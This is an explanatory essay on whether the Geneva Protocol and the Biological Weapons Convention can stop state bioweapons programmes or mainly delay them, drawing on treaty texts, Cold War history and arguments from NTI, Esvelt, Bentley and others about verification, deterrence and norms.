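# Can Treaties Prevent State Bioweapons Programmes, or Do They Mainly Buy Time for Preparedness?

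## What the treaties ban, and what it would mean to prevent a programme

Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or toxins (poisons that living things produce, or synthetic versions of them) to harm people, animals or crops. A weapon usually has two parts, the agent and a means of delivering it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of biological weapons in war. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, also bans its parties from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring them. It was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, and 189 states now belong to it.

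The BWC has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which helped draft it, broke it on an enormous scale. So people who work on biological risk disagree about what such a treaty is good for. Some think it can do little more than delay a government determined to get these weapons while other countries prepare. Others think the ban already does far more than that, or could if it had inspectors. Much of the disagreement is about what the treaties require states to do and what people mean by "preventing" a programme.

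### The 1925 ban on use

The Geneva Protocol was a by-product of a 1925 conference on the arms trade. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Jean Pascal Zanders, 2026) traces it to a United States proposal to ban exports of poison gas. Delegates from countries without a chemical industry saw that this would leave them without gas while their better-equipped neighbours remained free to use it. A trade ban made sense only alongside a ban on use, so the conference wrote a ban on use as a separate document, about a page long, and opened it to every state. The Polish delegate, General Kazimierz Sosnkowski, insisted on adding bacteriological warfare. He argued that countries could make such weapons "more easily, more cheaply and with absolute secrecy", and secrecy is still the main difficulty in preventing a programme.

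The Protocol was weaker than it looks. It was a contract whose parties agreed to be bound only "as between themselves". It gave no protection to a state that had not joined, to a colony or to an insurgent group, and if one side in a war broke it, the other could reply in kind. Many governments spelled this out in formal reservations when they joined. This made the Protocol in effect a no-first-use agreement, according to NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, a guide from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Governments could still lawfully research, produce and stockpile biological weapons before a war. Several major powers had active programmes by the Second World War, and Japan used biological weapons in China, as Barry de Vries recounts in the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026).

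The ban on use has grown stronger since then. Most parties have withdrawn their reservations, and Zanders reports that most countries and legal scholars now regard the rule as customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined the Protocol. Since 1987, the Protocol has also given the UN Secretary-General a legal basis for investigating alleged chemical or biological attacks, but this does not give anyone the right to inspect a laboratory on suspicion of making weapons.

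### What the BWC added

For years diplomats tried and failed to ban chemical and biological weapons together. Talks progressed once Britain had proposed dealing with biological weapons first and the United States had given up its own. In August 1971 the United States submitted a draft treaty, and the Soviet Union and six allies separately submitted an identical one. The UN General Assembly approved the text that December by 110 votes to none.

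In Article I, the core of the treaty, parties promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have "no justification for ...". The article does not list forbidden germs. Parties also give up weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to use such agents for hostile ends. The words "never in any circumstances" close the old loophole that let states keep biological weapons to retaliate against a biological attack.

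Lawyers call this test of purpose the general purpose criterion. It exists because delegates in the 1920s found that they couldn't simply outlaw the chemicals in poison gas, many of which also had ordinary commercial uses. Biological knowledge, equipment and research are also dual-use, meaning that they serve both peaceful and hostile ends. A company that makes vaccines has to grow dangerous organisms, and any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has the potential to make biological weapons, as NTI notes in its overview of the BWC. The drafters banned a purpose rather than the materials because banning the materials would have outlawed much of medicine.

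The treaty's wording covers new organisms, so it does not need amending whenever scientists create one. The parties review the treaty about every five years, and at the Seventh BWC Review Conference (2011) they reaffirmed that Article I applies to all relevant scientific developments. They also confirmed that using biological weapons violates Article I, although the word "use" does not appear there.

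The drawback is that cheating is hard to prove. Suppose two laboratories hold the same bacterium, one to test a vaccine and the other to fill a weapon. Only the first is lawful, and the difference is what the people running them intend. The quantity held is some evidence, since a vaccine trial needs only a limited amount. But the treaty sets no thresholds, and in practice each government is the first to judge its own work. Delivery systems are probably better evidence, because a bomb designed to spread disease has no medical use, but a programme can go a long way before it builds one.

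The BWC allows defensive work. Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, a professor of international law who wrote the introductory note on the treaty for the UN's legal library, takes the permitted "prophylactic" and "protective" purposes to cover vaccines, antidotes, protective clothing and air filtration, and the research behind them. Article I's list of banned activities also begins with "develop" and does not include research as such. A government can therefore build biodefence (the means to detect, block, treat and trace a biological attack) as fast as it likes without breaking the treaty, but it can also describe a lot of suspicious work as defence.

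### The duties that follow, and who enforces them

Article II gave the parties nine months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy any banned items they had or divert them to peaceful purposes. Article III forbids them to pass biological weapons to anyone or help anyone make them. Article IV requires each state to prohibit and prevent such work on its territory, which in practice means measures such as criminal law and export controls. These measures help against terrorists and private companies, but they do much less to stop a programme run by the government itself, because the police who enforce the law answer to that government.

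No international agency checks any of this. Other arms-control treaties of the time did provide for checks. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a Latin American treaty set up its own agency. The BWC's only permanent staff, the Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, began as three people doing administrative work. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001. A working group on strengthening the treaty is due to report to the next review conference in 2027, and in September 2026 NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) counted five negotiating days left to finish that report. The parties have promised to send one another yearly declarations about their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks and vaccine factories, but the promise is not legally binding and most states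 have ignored it. NTI records that 48 of at least 175 members submitted a declaration for 2016.

A state that suspects another of cheating starts by talking to it, because Article V obliges the parties to consult. If that fails, Article VI lets it take a complaint, with evidence, to the UN Security Council. The Council may then open an investigation, and every party has agreed to cooperate. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), a briefing by an independent group that follows the Council, explains that such a resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each hold a veto, so any of them can block an investigation of itself or an ally.

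Russia brought the first Article VI complaint in 2022, some months after it invaded Ukraine, and accused Ukraine and the United States of breaking the treaty in Ukrainian laboratories. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance of Biological Weapons* (2022) records two votes in favour (Russia and China), three against (the United States, the United Kingdom and France) and ten abstentions. With only two of 15 votes, the draft would have failed even without a veto. Norway's delegate said that the documents consisted mostly of Russia's own assertions. Mexico's delegate doubted that a commission could be set up and report within 28 days, as the Russian draft required. The draft called for all 15 Council members to sit on that commission, which would have included the accuser and one of the accused.

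The duty to help victims also depends on the Security Council. Article VII obliges parties to assist a state that a violation has put in danger, but only "if the Security Council decides" that this has happened. Zanders (2018), in *The Meaning of ‘Emergency Assistance’*, counts it among the treaty's more obscure provisions. The attacker, or a friend of the attacker, may be able to veto the Council's decision. Other countries can still send doctors and drugs voluntarily without waiting for the Council.

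A party can also withdraw from the BWC. Article XIII requires it to give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, with a statement of the "extraordinary events" that have put its supreme interests at risk. This requirement is easy to meet because the state decides for itself whether such events have occurred. But withdrawing would lead other countries to suspect it of seeking biological weapons. Since the treaty has no inspectors, a government that wants the weapons does better to remain a party and lie about its programme, as the Soviet Union did.

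### Who is outside

UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from the UN's disarmament office, lists eight states that are not parties. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified. Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, so the list is still shrinking slowly. UNODA estimates Chad's share of the treaty's costs at $64 and Israel's at $11,922, so money is not what keeps the remaining states out.

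Egypt, Israel and Syria are the most important absentees. All three have substantial armed forces and have fought wars in the same region, and each can cite the others as a reason for staying out. The other five are poor or small, and their absence probably reflects overstretched ministries more than any interest in weapons.

But membership is a poor guide to which states pose a danger. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* (2024), the US State Department raised concerns in 2024 about compliance by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, all of which are parties. If those suspicions are even partly right, getting the last eight states to join would leave most of the problem unsolved.

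### What "prevent" can mean

People who say the BWC does or does not prevent state programmes (organised government efforts to develop or produce biological weapons) may have any of several outcomes in mind.

| "Prevent" in the sense of | What would count as success | What in the treaties bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a start | A government that could build the weapons never begins | Article I |
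| Ending a programme | A government shuts its programme and destroys the stocks | Article II |
| Keeping it small | The work goes on with fewer people, sites and tests than the government wanted | Article I, which makes open work impossible |
| Slowing it | Usable weapons arrive years later than they would have | Article III, export controls under Article IV |
| Exposing it | Other governments find out in time to act | Articles V and VI, yearly declarations |
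| Stopping use | The weapons exist and nobody uses them | The Geneva Protocol, Article I, Article VII |

Preventing a state from ever starting a programme would be the biggest success and the hardest to observe, because a programme that never began leaves no evidence. De Vries writes for the Lieber Institute that the number of states under suspicion has fallen since the 1960s. The ban could explain this decline, but so could governments deciding that the weapons were not much use to them.

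Programmes can end without a treaty. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, before any international agreement required it, and ordered the stocks destroyed. CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland, reproduces an account that describes this as a reversal of the usual order, in which states negotiate first and disarm afterwards. Nixon endorsed the principles of a draft convention in the same announcement, so a ban was already under discussion. But the BWC entered into force more than five years later, so it cannot have caused his decision, which helped to make the treaty possible.

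Some of these goals conflict. While biological weapons were legal, a government had military reasons to keep its programme secret but no legal ones. Once they were illegal, any government that kept a programme had to hide it. Secrecy is expensive and awkward, and it may well keep a programme small and slow, but it also makes the programme harder to expose. It took UN inspectors to uncover Iraq's programme after the 1991 Gulf War, and the Security Council had created their inspectorate outside the BWC.

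The record on use looks better, though it is unclear how much credit the treaties deserve. De Vries finds no use by a state since the 1960s. There have been accusations. In 1981, for example, the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins to its allies in Laos and Cambodia, and two UN expert groups could not settle the matter. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), a historical review, rates the Protocol "only a qualified success" and suggests that deterrence, technical limits and the difficulty of controlling the weapons may also explain why no one has used them on a mass scale. A general might decline to release a disease that could infect his own troops even if no treaty banned it.

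A treaty can therefore fail on one row of the table and succeed on another. The BWC did not end the Soviet programme or keep it small. That is a serious failure, but we cannot infer from it how many other governments, if any, decided never to start a programme because of the treaty.

Here, a "determined state" means a government that wants biological weapons enough to accept the consequences and risks of breaking a ban. If the only evidence of determination is that a state cheated, then "no treaty can stop a determined state" is true only by definition. Testing the claim against evidence would require a way to identify determined governments beforehand and some idea of how many there are.

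### Two ways of buying time

"Buying time" causes a different confusion, because people use it for two delays that have little in common.

One is a delay in the arrival of weapons. A treaty makes a programme start later, move more slowly or stay smaller, and other governments use the time to build up their preparedness, meaning the defences and plans in place before anything happens. This delay would last years or decades, and it ends when a state has a working weapon.

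The other is a delay in the spread of infection. Once an attack or outbreak has begun, masks, respirators and cleaner air slow the spread while scientists identify the agent and develop vaccines and drugs against it. This delay lasts weeks or months, until a treatment reaches the people who need it.

Treaties can supply only the first kind, while masks supply the second whether or not any treaty exists. The two are connected only in that a government can use the years it gains from a ban to stockpile the equipment that will later gain it months. If a ban holds a programme back for ten years and nobody buys a respirator in that time, the world is still spared ten years of danger, but everyone is just as exposed at the end. The case that masks would work in a pandemic and the case that the BWC delays anyone's weapons therefore have to be judged separately.

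There are three main positions in the debate over the treaty. The first is that the ban cannot stop a determined state and mainly buys time, which governments should use to build defences. The second is that the ban changes intentions, because a norm, or shared expectation, that decent states do not make weapons out of disease keeps most governments from ever wanting them. The third is that the ban needs a binding verification system, which India and Brazil both called for in the Security Council in 2022, and will work once it has one.

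## The case that a ban cannot stop a determined state and mainly buys time

The argument that treaties mainly buy time runs roughly like this:

1. A government has money, trained scientists and its own territory, where it can keep secrets.
2. Work on weapons looks much like work on vaccines, so outsiders rarely get conclusive evidence.
3. Governments that break bans on such weapons have mostly paid little for it.
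4. So a state that wants a biological weapons programme can have one.
5. A ban still makes the programme slower and more expensive, and it slows the spread of the weapons.
6. That delay has lasting value only if other countries use it to build defences.

This is a reconstruction, pieced together from people who each hold some of these steps and in several cases reject the others.

### Money, territory and secrecy

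In *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023), who all worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative at the time, argue that governments have a realistic chance of keeping materials, equipment and expertise away from terrorist groups, which are usually short of money and trained people. Many states have plenty of both, which makes it "extremely difficult and perhaps even impossible" to constrain what they can do. For the same reason, the three consider export controls a weak barrier to states. Members of the Australia Group, mostly Western countries that coordinate such controls, can refuse to sell equipment to a government, but they can't stop it from training its own biologists.

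A government also decides who enters its laboratories and what the staff know. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at the funder Open Philanthropy, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 about a giant Soviet plague institute. He said most people there thought they were only fighting plague, while an inner circle used their results to make weapons.

But determined, well-funded states often fail to produce a weapon, as Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in an essay in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024). Iraq spent two decades on its programme, with ample funds and foreign help, but got meagre results because it lacked specialists and its leaders meddled in technical decisions. She finds that most countries that tried never developed a working weapon, and that the two that did, the United States and the Soviet Union, got poor value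 for what they spent. She also blames the demands of secrecy for these poor results.

If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, step 4 holds much better for programmes than for weapons. The ban may also cause some programmes to fail for good, because a programme that has to hide can't recruit openly or invite outside experts to find its mistakes. The Soviet Union shows that a rich enough state can overcome these difficulties. In 2024 she doubted that AI would remove the need for experts, since much laboratory skill never gets written down. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so this part of her case most needs rechecking.

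### Evidence that stays ambiguous

The United States makes large amounts of botulinum toxin every year, mostly for cosmetic and medical use. Iran is a major destination for cosmetic procedures, and American analysts probably look closely at the toxin made there. Nathan Paxton, who edited the collection, thinks an adversary's interpretation of either country's production depends mostly on what it already believed about that country.

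Inspections would be of limited help. Yassif and colleagues point out that inspectors could learn exactly which organisms a laboratory handles and still not know whether it is developing a weapon. Tristan Volpe's essay in the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection explains why this problem is worse in biology than in most fields. He and Jane Vaynman studied the weapons technologies of the past 150 years, asking how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use of each technology and how deeply it is integrated into the civilian economy and the rest of the armed forces.

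It is hard to tell whether a nuclear fuel plant serves civilian or military purposes, but these plants are fairly separate from other activities, so states can tolerate intrusive inspections. Many conventional weapons are integrated with the rest of a country's forces, but they are easy to recognise, so light inspections are enough. Biotechnology is both hard to classify by purpose and closely tied to other activities. Inspectors would need extensive access to detect cheating, and that access would expose commercial and military secrets. Volpe calls this combination the "dead zone" for arms control.

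Ambiguous evidence can hide a programme, and it can also cause a false alarm that prompts another state to start one. During the Second World War, American officials feared that Germany must have a biological weapons programme because it had many skilled biologists. Hitler had banned the weapons, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that this fear helped to start the American programme.

The US government used a version of this argument in 2001, when it rejected the draft inspection protocol. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, the government argued that the protocol could not catch all cheaters. That is true, but a system that caught half of them would also fail this test, and it would still give a government considering cheating good reason to worry about being caught.

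In *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025), James Giordano, who directs a centre on future warfare at the US National Defense University, accepts most of the diagnosis but wants to repair the BWC rather than give up on prevention and wait for defences. He calls the treaty "normatively powerful" but says it lacks the means to inspect or to settle disputes, and he thinks some states may prefer it that way. He proposes a regularly updated technical annex, voluntary visits between countries and a standing body to assess contested laboratories.

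### Penalties for cheating

In 1961 Fred Iklé, who later directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published an article asking what happens after a treaty violation is detected. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection, Amanda Moodie Muldowney applies his question to biological weapons. Even when the evidence is good, the violator can obstruct the inspectors, accuse the other side of cheating first, call the evidence a fabrication or declare the treaty obsolete. Muldowney writes that Russia has used all of these tactics over the past decade. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget.

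No party to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) can retaliate in kind against a biological attack without breaking the treaty itself. A victim may also prefer to keep quiet, because an accusation could reveal how weak its hospitals are or lead to a war it doesn't want. After chemical attacks in Syria, the closest recent precedent, Russia vetoed attempts in the Security Council to condemn or sanction the Syrian government and voted against renewing the inquiry that was identifying those responsible.

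Governments can change how hard they punish, though. Germany, France and Sweden have brought cases against members of the Assad regime under universal jurisdiction, a principle that lets a country prosecute crimes committed abroad by foreigners. The response also depends heavily on who is attacked. Gregory Lewis, a former Oxford biosecurity researcher who wrote the collection's essay on attribution (working out who carried out an attack), notes that the United States made veiled nuclear threats during the 1990–91 Gulf War in case Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. The United States did not need anyone's vote to make those threats.

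Lewis, a forecaster, guesses that effective attribution would reduce future biological weapons activity worldwide by 10% to 25%. He reasons that about half the appeal of these weapons is the chance to attack covertly, and that attribution could remove at most half of that. Even a 25% reduction would leave most of the problem in place, but he thinks intelligence work to expose secret programmes would do more than attribution.

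Yassif and colleagues accept nearly all of the argument before step 4, including the lack of any defined way to hold violators to account, but they disagree with step 4 itself. They argue that if other countries can't take away a state's ability to build the weapons, those countries should try to make it less willing to, by making a programme riskier and less rewarding. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Yassif also objected to dropping a measure just because it has gaps. She wants layers of prevention, detection and response because each will sometimes fail.

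### Esvelt's strategy of delay

*Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) sets out the most developed strategy for buying time. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, argues that a virus released in several airports at once would spread too fast for any vaccine to stop it. He therefore wants to delay such an attack until countries can detect any spreading agent and protect nearly everyone from infection.

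Esvelt argues that the main barrier is knowing which viruses are likely to cause a new pandemic. He saw no credible example when he wrote, but he expected that once a scientist identified one and published its genome, thousands of people would have the skills to make it. He therefore proposes a "pandemic test-ban treaty", modelled on the nuclear test ban, to prohibit the few kinds of experiment that would show that a virus could cause a pandemic. He also wants companies to screen all orders for synthetic DNA, which he thinks could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold, and institutions to be liable for catastrophes that their publications make possible.

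Esvelt supports this with some arithmetic. He estimates that there are over a hundred times as many pandemic-capable viruses in nature as there are severe natural pandemics in a typical century. Any one of them therefore has less than a 1% chance of causing a natural pandemic in a hundred years, or about 0.01% a year. If publishing its identity creates a 1% chance each year that someone releases it on purpose, publication is about a hundred times more likely to cause a pandemic than to help avert one. The 1% chance of deliberate release is a guess, which Esvelt calls conservative, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. At 0.01% a year, the two risks would be equal.

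Esvelt worries less about states than about extremists, whom threats deter only somewhat, and he worries most about zealots who want mass death and whom nothing deters. He puts each of these two groups at more than a thousand. He counts fewer than 15 powerful nations and fewer than ten "rogue states" with an interest in pandemic agents, and he thinks deterrence works on both. He considers these agents "strategically useless to nation-states" because they spread slowly and kill indiscriminately, although he concedes that the Soviet programme shows states acting against their own interests.

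His treaty reflects this, since it "need only prevent reputable but security-naive parties" from doing the experiments and publishing the results. A rogue state could announce that it had found such a virus, but the data are easy to fake and nobody would believe it without an independent check. Esvelt has designed a treaty that works without stopping a determined state, which is different from arguing that treaties can't stop one. His reasoning about usefulness also doesn't cover agents that don't pass from person to person, which are much easier to aim and which a government might find a use for. The BWC bans those agents too, but a test ban on pandemic research would do nothing about them.

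### Who wants the time, and for what

Snyder-Beattie is easy to misread in the same way. He told 80,000 Hours that prevention is "Plan A" and takes most of his budget, in a chapter whose heading includes the warning that it "might not work". The prevention he described was screening DNA orders, putting guardrails on AI models and discouraging work on mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. He did not discuss arms-control treaties as something to fund. His plan to "buy time" meant slowing an outbreak with masks, protected buildings and early detection, not delaying a weapons programme.

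One of his examples is evidence against the thesis. Nearly all the scientists who might have built mirror bacteria now agree that nobody should, and he thinks this taboo has reduced the risk by a factor of perhaps two to four, even though no inspector enforces it. Persuading a small group of scientists is much easier than persuading a defence ministry, but if his estimate is right, an unenforced norm has done more than buy time.

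In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), he and Piers Millett also warned that a breakdown of the BWC could give states reasons to develop weapons capable of threatening human survival. Their warning implies that the treaty restrains states to some degree now.

*Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity*, a self-described draft on an online forum, comes closest to making the last two steps of the argument. It argues that better prevention and detection "only delay the eventual outbreak", so more people should work on air filtration, protective equipment and germ-killing light. But its author is mainly concerned with terrorists, and admits that even as "czar" of the field's resources, they would shift those resources only slightly.

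Others have shared the pessimism about treaties but not the faith in defences. A commentary published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, during Bill Clinton's presidency predicted that even stringent BWC inspections would "fail to stop the spread of such weapons". It was almost as pessimistic about Clinton's plans for disease surveillance and vaccine stockpiles, so by its reasoning there was little point in buying time. *Arms Control without Arms Control* (Roberts, 2003), a paper for a US Air Force research institute, declared the inspection protocol a failure and proposed a "new paradigm" for fighting the threat.

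The most ambitious proposal for using the time a ban buys came from a 2019 workshop held by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, and the Council on Strategic Risks. It aimed to make biological weapons "obsolete". If defences became that good, a government would have little to gain from a programme, and by delaying programmes until then, the ban would have helped prevent them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this is far off, because the response to COVID-19 convinced her that the United States lacks the surveillance, public health system and public cooperation that such a defence would need.

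### When is a state "determined"?

If cheating is the only sign of determination, the claim that a ban cannot stop a determined state is true by definition. Its defenders can say that any state that complied wasn't determined enough, and they can't cite the Soviet violation as evidence.

Part of the trouble is that determination has a price. A government that weighs the matter coolly will start a programme if

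*B* > *C* + *pL*

where *B* is what it expects to gain, *C* is the cost of working in secret, *p* is the chance of exposure and *L* is what it would lose if exposed. While *p* and *L* are small, even a mildly interested government might go ahead, so cheating on the BWC as it stands does not prove unusual determination. Inspectors would raise *p* and reliable sanctions would raise *L*, while good defences would lower *B*. A state that this treaty failed to stop might have stayed out of the business under a stronger one.

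Governments don't always decide rationally. Snyder-Beattie describes weapons programmes that developed bureaucratic interests of their own and stopped serving any strategic purpose. Lewis thinks dictatorships built around one person are more prone to misjudgement and harder to deter reliably. The claim that a ban mainly buys time may well be right for states like these, but someone has to identify them before knowing whether they cheated.

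A testable version would use signs that are visible in advance and don't depend on suspicions of a current biological programme:

- The government faces an enemy, at home or abroad, that it can't match by other means, and it has no nuclear weapons. Paxton cites research by Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang which found that countries appear much less likely to start seeking biological weapons once they have nuclear ones.
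- It has already accepted sanctions or isolation to keep some other banned weapon.
- One leader or a small security service makes the decision, and nobody else can block it.
- It ran a biological programme before joining the ban, and the organisations that did the work still exist.

Skilled biologists and vaccine factories should not be on the list, because too many harmless countries have them. Suspicion alone should not be on it either. W. Seth Carus, whose survey the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection cites, judged that 18 of the 44 countries suspected of seeking biological weapons since 1915 had probably never had a programme.

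If the thesis is right, states that show most of these signs should run programmes about as often inside the treaty as outside it, but the programmes inside should progress more slowly or stay smaller. If most such states inside the treaty have no programme, a ban can probably stop determined states. If programmes inside the treaty progress as fast as those outside, the ban doesn't buy time.

Such a test would be rough because there are few cases, some programmes may still be secret, and states choose whether to join a treaty. The signs are also imperfect. The Soviet Union in 1975 had an existing programme and a closed leadership, but its huge nuclear arsenal would have made its score too low, given its later conduct.

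Paxton doubts that outsiders can read a state's intentions accurately in real time, and he borrows a distinction from Vipin Narang's work on nuclear weapons that complicates the scoring further. Some states hide, pursuing a weapon in secret even if that slows them down. Others hedge, building skills that would shorten the route to a weapon while putting off the decision to pursue one. There is no evidence that any state has deliberately hedged with biological weapons, though such hedging would be hard to detect. A hedging state could appear fully determined yet put off starting a programme for decades, possibly because of the ban.

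## The case that the ban prevents programmes by changing what states want

A government that wants biological weapons badly enough can probably start a programme, and most people who think the ban works accept this. They argue that few governments ever want the weapons that much, partly because of the ban.

Paxton writes in the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection that states probably don't pursue biological weapons simply to have them. The weapons serve some larger goal, such as security, prestige or the survival of a regime, and interest in them should rise and fall with that goal. If he is right, a state's determination to acquire them depends partly on circumstances, and a ban can be one of those circumstances. A ban that changed what states want would reduce *B*, the expected gain, in the inequality *B* > *C* + *pL*. It might also keep a government from ever making that calculation.

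### The taboo

Michelle Bentley, a professor of international relations at Royal Holloway, University of London, has made the fullest case that the norm matters. In *The Biological Weapons Taboo* (2023), she argues that people find deliberate disease so disgusting that governments rule it out. Disease is invisible and gets inside the body, and people can't escape an infection they already carry. Her later essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative splits the taboo into disgust at the weapon, stigma (the social rejection of anyone who has the weapon) and "fetishisation" (treating the threat as exceptional and giving it priority over others).

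The taboo shows in how governments talk. Several nuclear powers parade their missiles, but no government today admits to having or wanting biological weapons, including those the United States suspects. The preamble to the BWC calls their use "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". James Leonard, the chief American negotiator, said the aim was to get a norm "on the books". In *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention*, Glenn Cross, a former US intelligence officer, and Lynn Klotz, an arms-control scientist, report that he also called the treaty a "gentleman's agreement". They think the drafters knew they had no means of enforcing the rule but thought it worth having anyway.

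Bentley complains that experts praise the norm and then ignore it. She criticises the strategy of Yassif and colleagues, who call the BWC essential for upholding the norm but propose only measures that change what a government stands to gain or lose. She thinks such measures leave the motive in place, so it could resurface, whereas the taboo removes it. She wants governments to condemn biological warfare as wrong in itself rather than as a miscalculation, and to write its human consequences into agreed documents. Her model is the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which its supporters designed to stigmatise those weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, so it isn't yet evidence that stigma changes the minds of governments that value a weapon.

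She also offers a deliberately provocative thought experiment: if every government fully accepted the taboo, nobody would want the weapons and no other control would be necessary. This is true only by definition, because fully accepting the taboo means not wanting the weapons.

Bentley has better evidence from the early 1990s, when Moscow admitted to the Soviet programme. The United States did not respond by restarting the programme it had renounced in 1969, and she thinks the revelation strengthened condemnation of biological weapons. If governments cared only about military advantage, one of them might have started a programme in response. But this was an easy test, because the United States had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had just collapsed.

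Cross and Klotz, who also value the norm, suspect that most countries accept it because they think biological weapons have no military use. Bentley replies that other analysts see military uses for them, in which case uselessness can't fully explain why states forgo them.

### Reassurance

Governments have often started programmes because they feared that a rival had one. Clarisse Bertherat and three colleagues at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research give examples in an essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Other governments had only fragmentary knowledge of Germany's sabotage campaign against animals during the First World War, and this appears to have encouraged several of them to start offensive programmes between the wars. A generation later, fear of a Nazi programme that did not exist encouraged the United States to start its own. A government that is confident its rivals aren't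 arming no longer has this reason to arm.

Even without inspectors, a ban can provide some of that confidence, because a rival that has joined can't openly train troops to use the weapons or include them in its war plans. Visits by foreign experts add a little more. In 2011 France proposed that governments invite such experts to review parts of their biological work, and 35 countries have since taken part in such exercises.

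Cross and Klotz think reassurance was also the real purpose of the inspection protocol that collapsed in 2001. Its final draft used the word "transparency" dozens of times but never used "verification". They think its main value was to stop one country from misreading another's laboratories and arming in response. If so, the American objection that the protocol couldn't catch every cheater had little bearing on that purpose.

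States get little reassurance today. By December 2023, 47 parties had never submitted a yearly declaration, and nobody is responsible for following up doubtful ones. Governments that host visits choose the visitors and decide what they see. Bertherat and her colleagues also expect states hostile to the West to distrust evidence that Western groups gather from public sources. Reassurance therefore works best between governments that already partly trust each other, which are also the least likely to arm against each other.

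A treaty can falsely reassure a state that its rivals have disarmed. The United States stayed disarmed while the Soviet Union secretly built up its programme. If the treaty helped keep the United States from rearming, it prevented an American programme but left the country exposed to the Soviet one.

### Opponents at home

In the early 1960s Matthew Meselson, a young Harvard biochemist working for the summer at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, toured Fort Detrick, the centre of the American programme. He asked his guide why the country made these weapons. "It's a lot cheaper than nuclear weapons," the guide said. Meselson thought this was a reason to stop, because a superpower with nuclear weapons had no interest in showing others how to make war cheaply. Some years later, at Boston airport, he ran into Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague who now advised President Nixon.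 Kissinger took Meselson's reports to Nixon and, according to Cross and Klotz, they convinced the president.

Meselson won without a treaty, by appealing to the national interest. A ban lets someone in his position also argue that the work is illegal, and it gives officials who already dislike a programme a respectable reason to block it. It may also make scientists harder to recruit. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports that American weapons scientists, many of them from leading universities, needed about 20 years to acquire their expertise. If the skills take that long to learn, a programme could suffer if even a few scientists refused to join.

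Moodie Muldowney also points to the threat of prosecution. In November 2023, a group of Syrian activists called on states to create an international tribunal to prosecute the use of chemical weapons, which could start with six to eight member countries. She thinks lawyers could adapt this approach to biological weapons and bring cases against anyone who helps a state build them, including the state's leader.

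This is plausible, but it rests more on reasoning than on documented refusals. Domestic opposition also needs courts, newspapers or at least officials who can safely object. And scientists can't refuse work that their managers hide from them, as managers did at the Soviet plague institute.

### A legal basis for outsiders to act

The BWC also affects what other countries can do about a suspected programme. Article III forbids parties from helping anyone make biological weapons, so a government that refuses to sell equipment to a suspicious buyer can say it is keeping a promise. Without the ban, the refusal would look more like commercial discrimination. Cross and Klotz describe the Australia Group as an offshoot of the treaty, but this slightly overstates the connection. The group began in 1985 with controls on chemicals, after Iraq had used chemical weapons and when no treaty banned their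 possession. Governments can coordinate export controls without a ban, though a ban makes the controls easier to defend.

Security Council Resolution 1540, passed in 2004, requires every UN member to keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and to control exports of related materials. It also binds countries outside the BWC, such as Israel and Egypt. The resolution is aimed mainly at terrorism, and Yassif and colleagues doubt the value of both it and export controls against states. Supporters of the ban can reply that having to buy equipment through front companies makes a programme slower and easier to notice.

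These controls are still controversial. NTI reports that at the BWC working group's August 2026 session, some delegations prioritised easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others defended their right to refuse transfers.

Exposure depends on the ban even more than trade controls do. If the weapons were legal, revealing a rival's programme would be little more than an intelligence success. After the Soviet weapons scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989, the British and American governments could accuse Moscow of violating the BWC. They did so privately, outside the treaty's procedures, possibly because they didn't want to share secret intelligence with so many other countries. President Boris Yeltsin renounced the programme in April 1992, but only after these two powerful governments had pressed Moscow over the violation.

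A clear rule may also make sanctions more effective. Moodie Muldowney cites research that found sanctions work better when the target knows exactly what it must do to have them lifted. The BWC at least sets a standard that the target can return to.

### Proposals to make the weapons less attractive

The Nuclear Threat Initiative collection grew out of a November 2023 workshop on how to discourage states from pursuing bioweapons. Its contributors give their own views, and they disagree. Many of them discuss a framework proposed by Yassif and colleagues, which calls for making biological research more transparent, getting better at tracing attacks, and holding violators to account.

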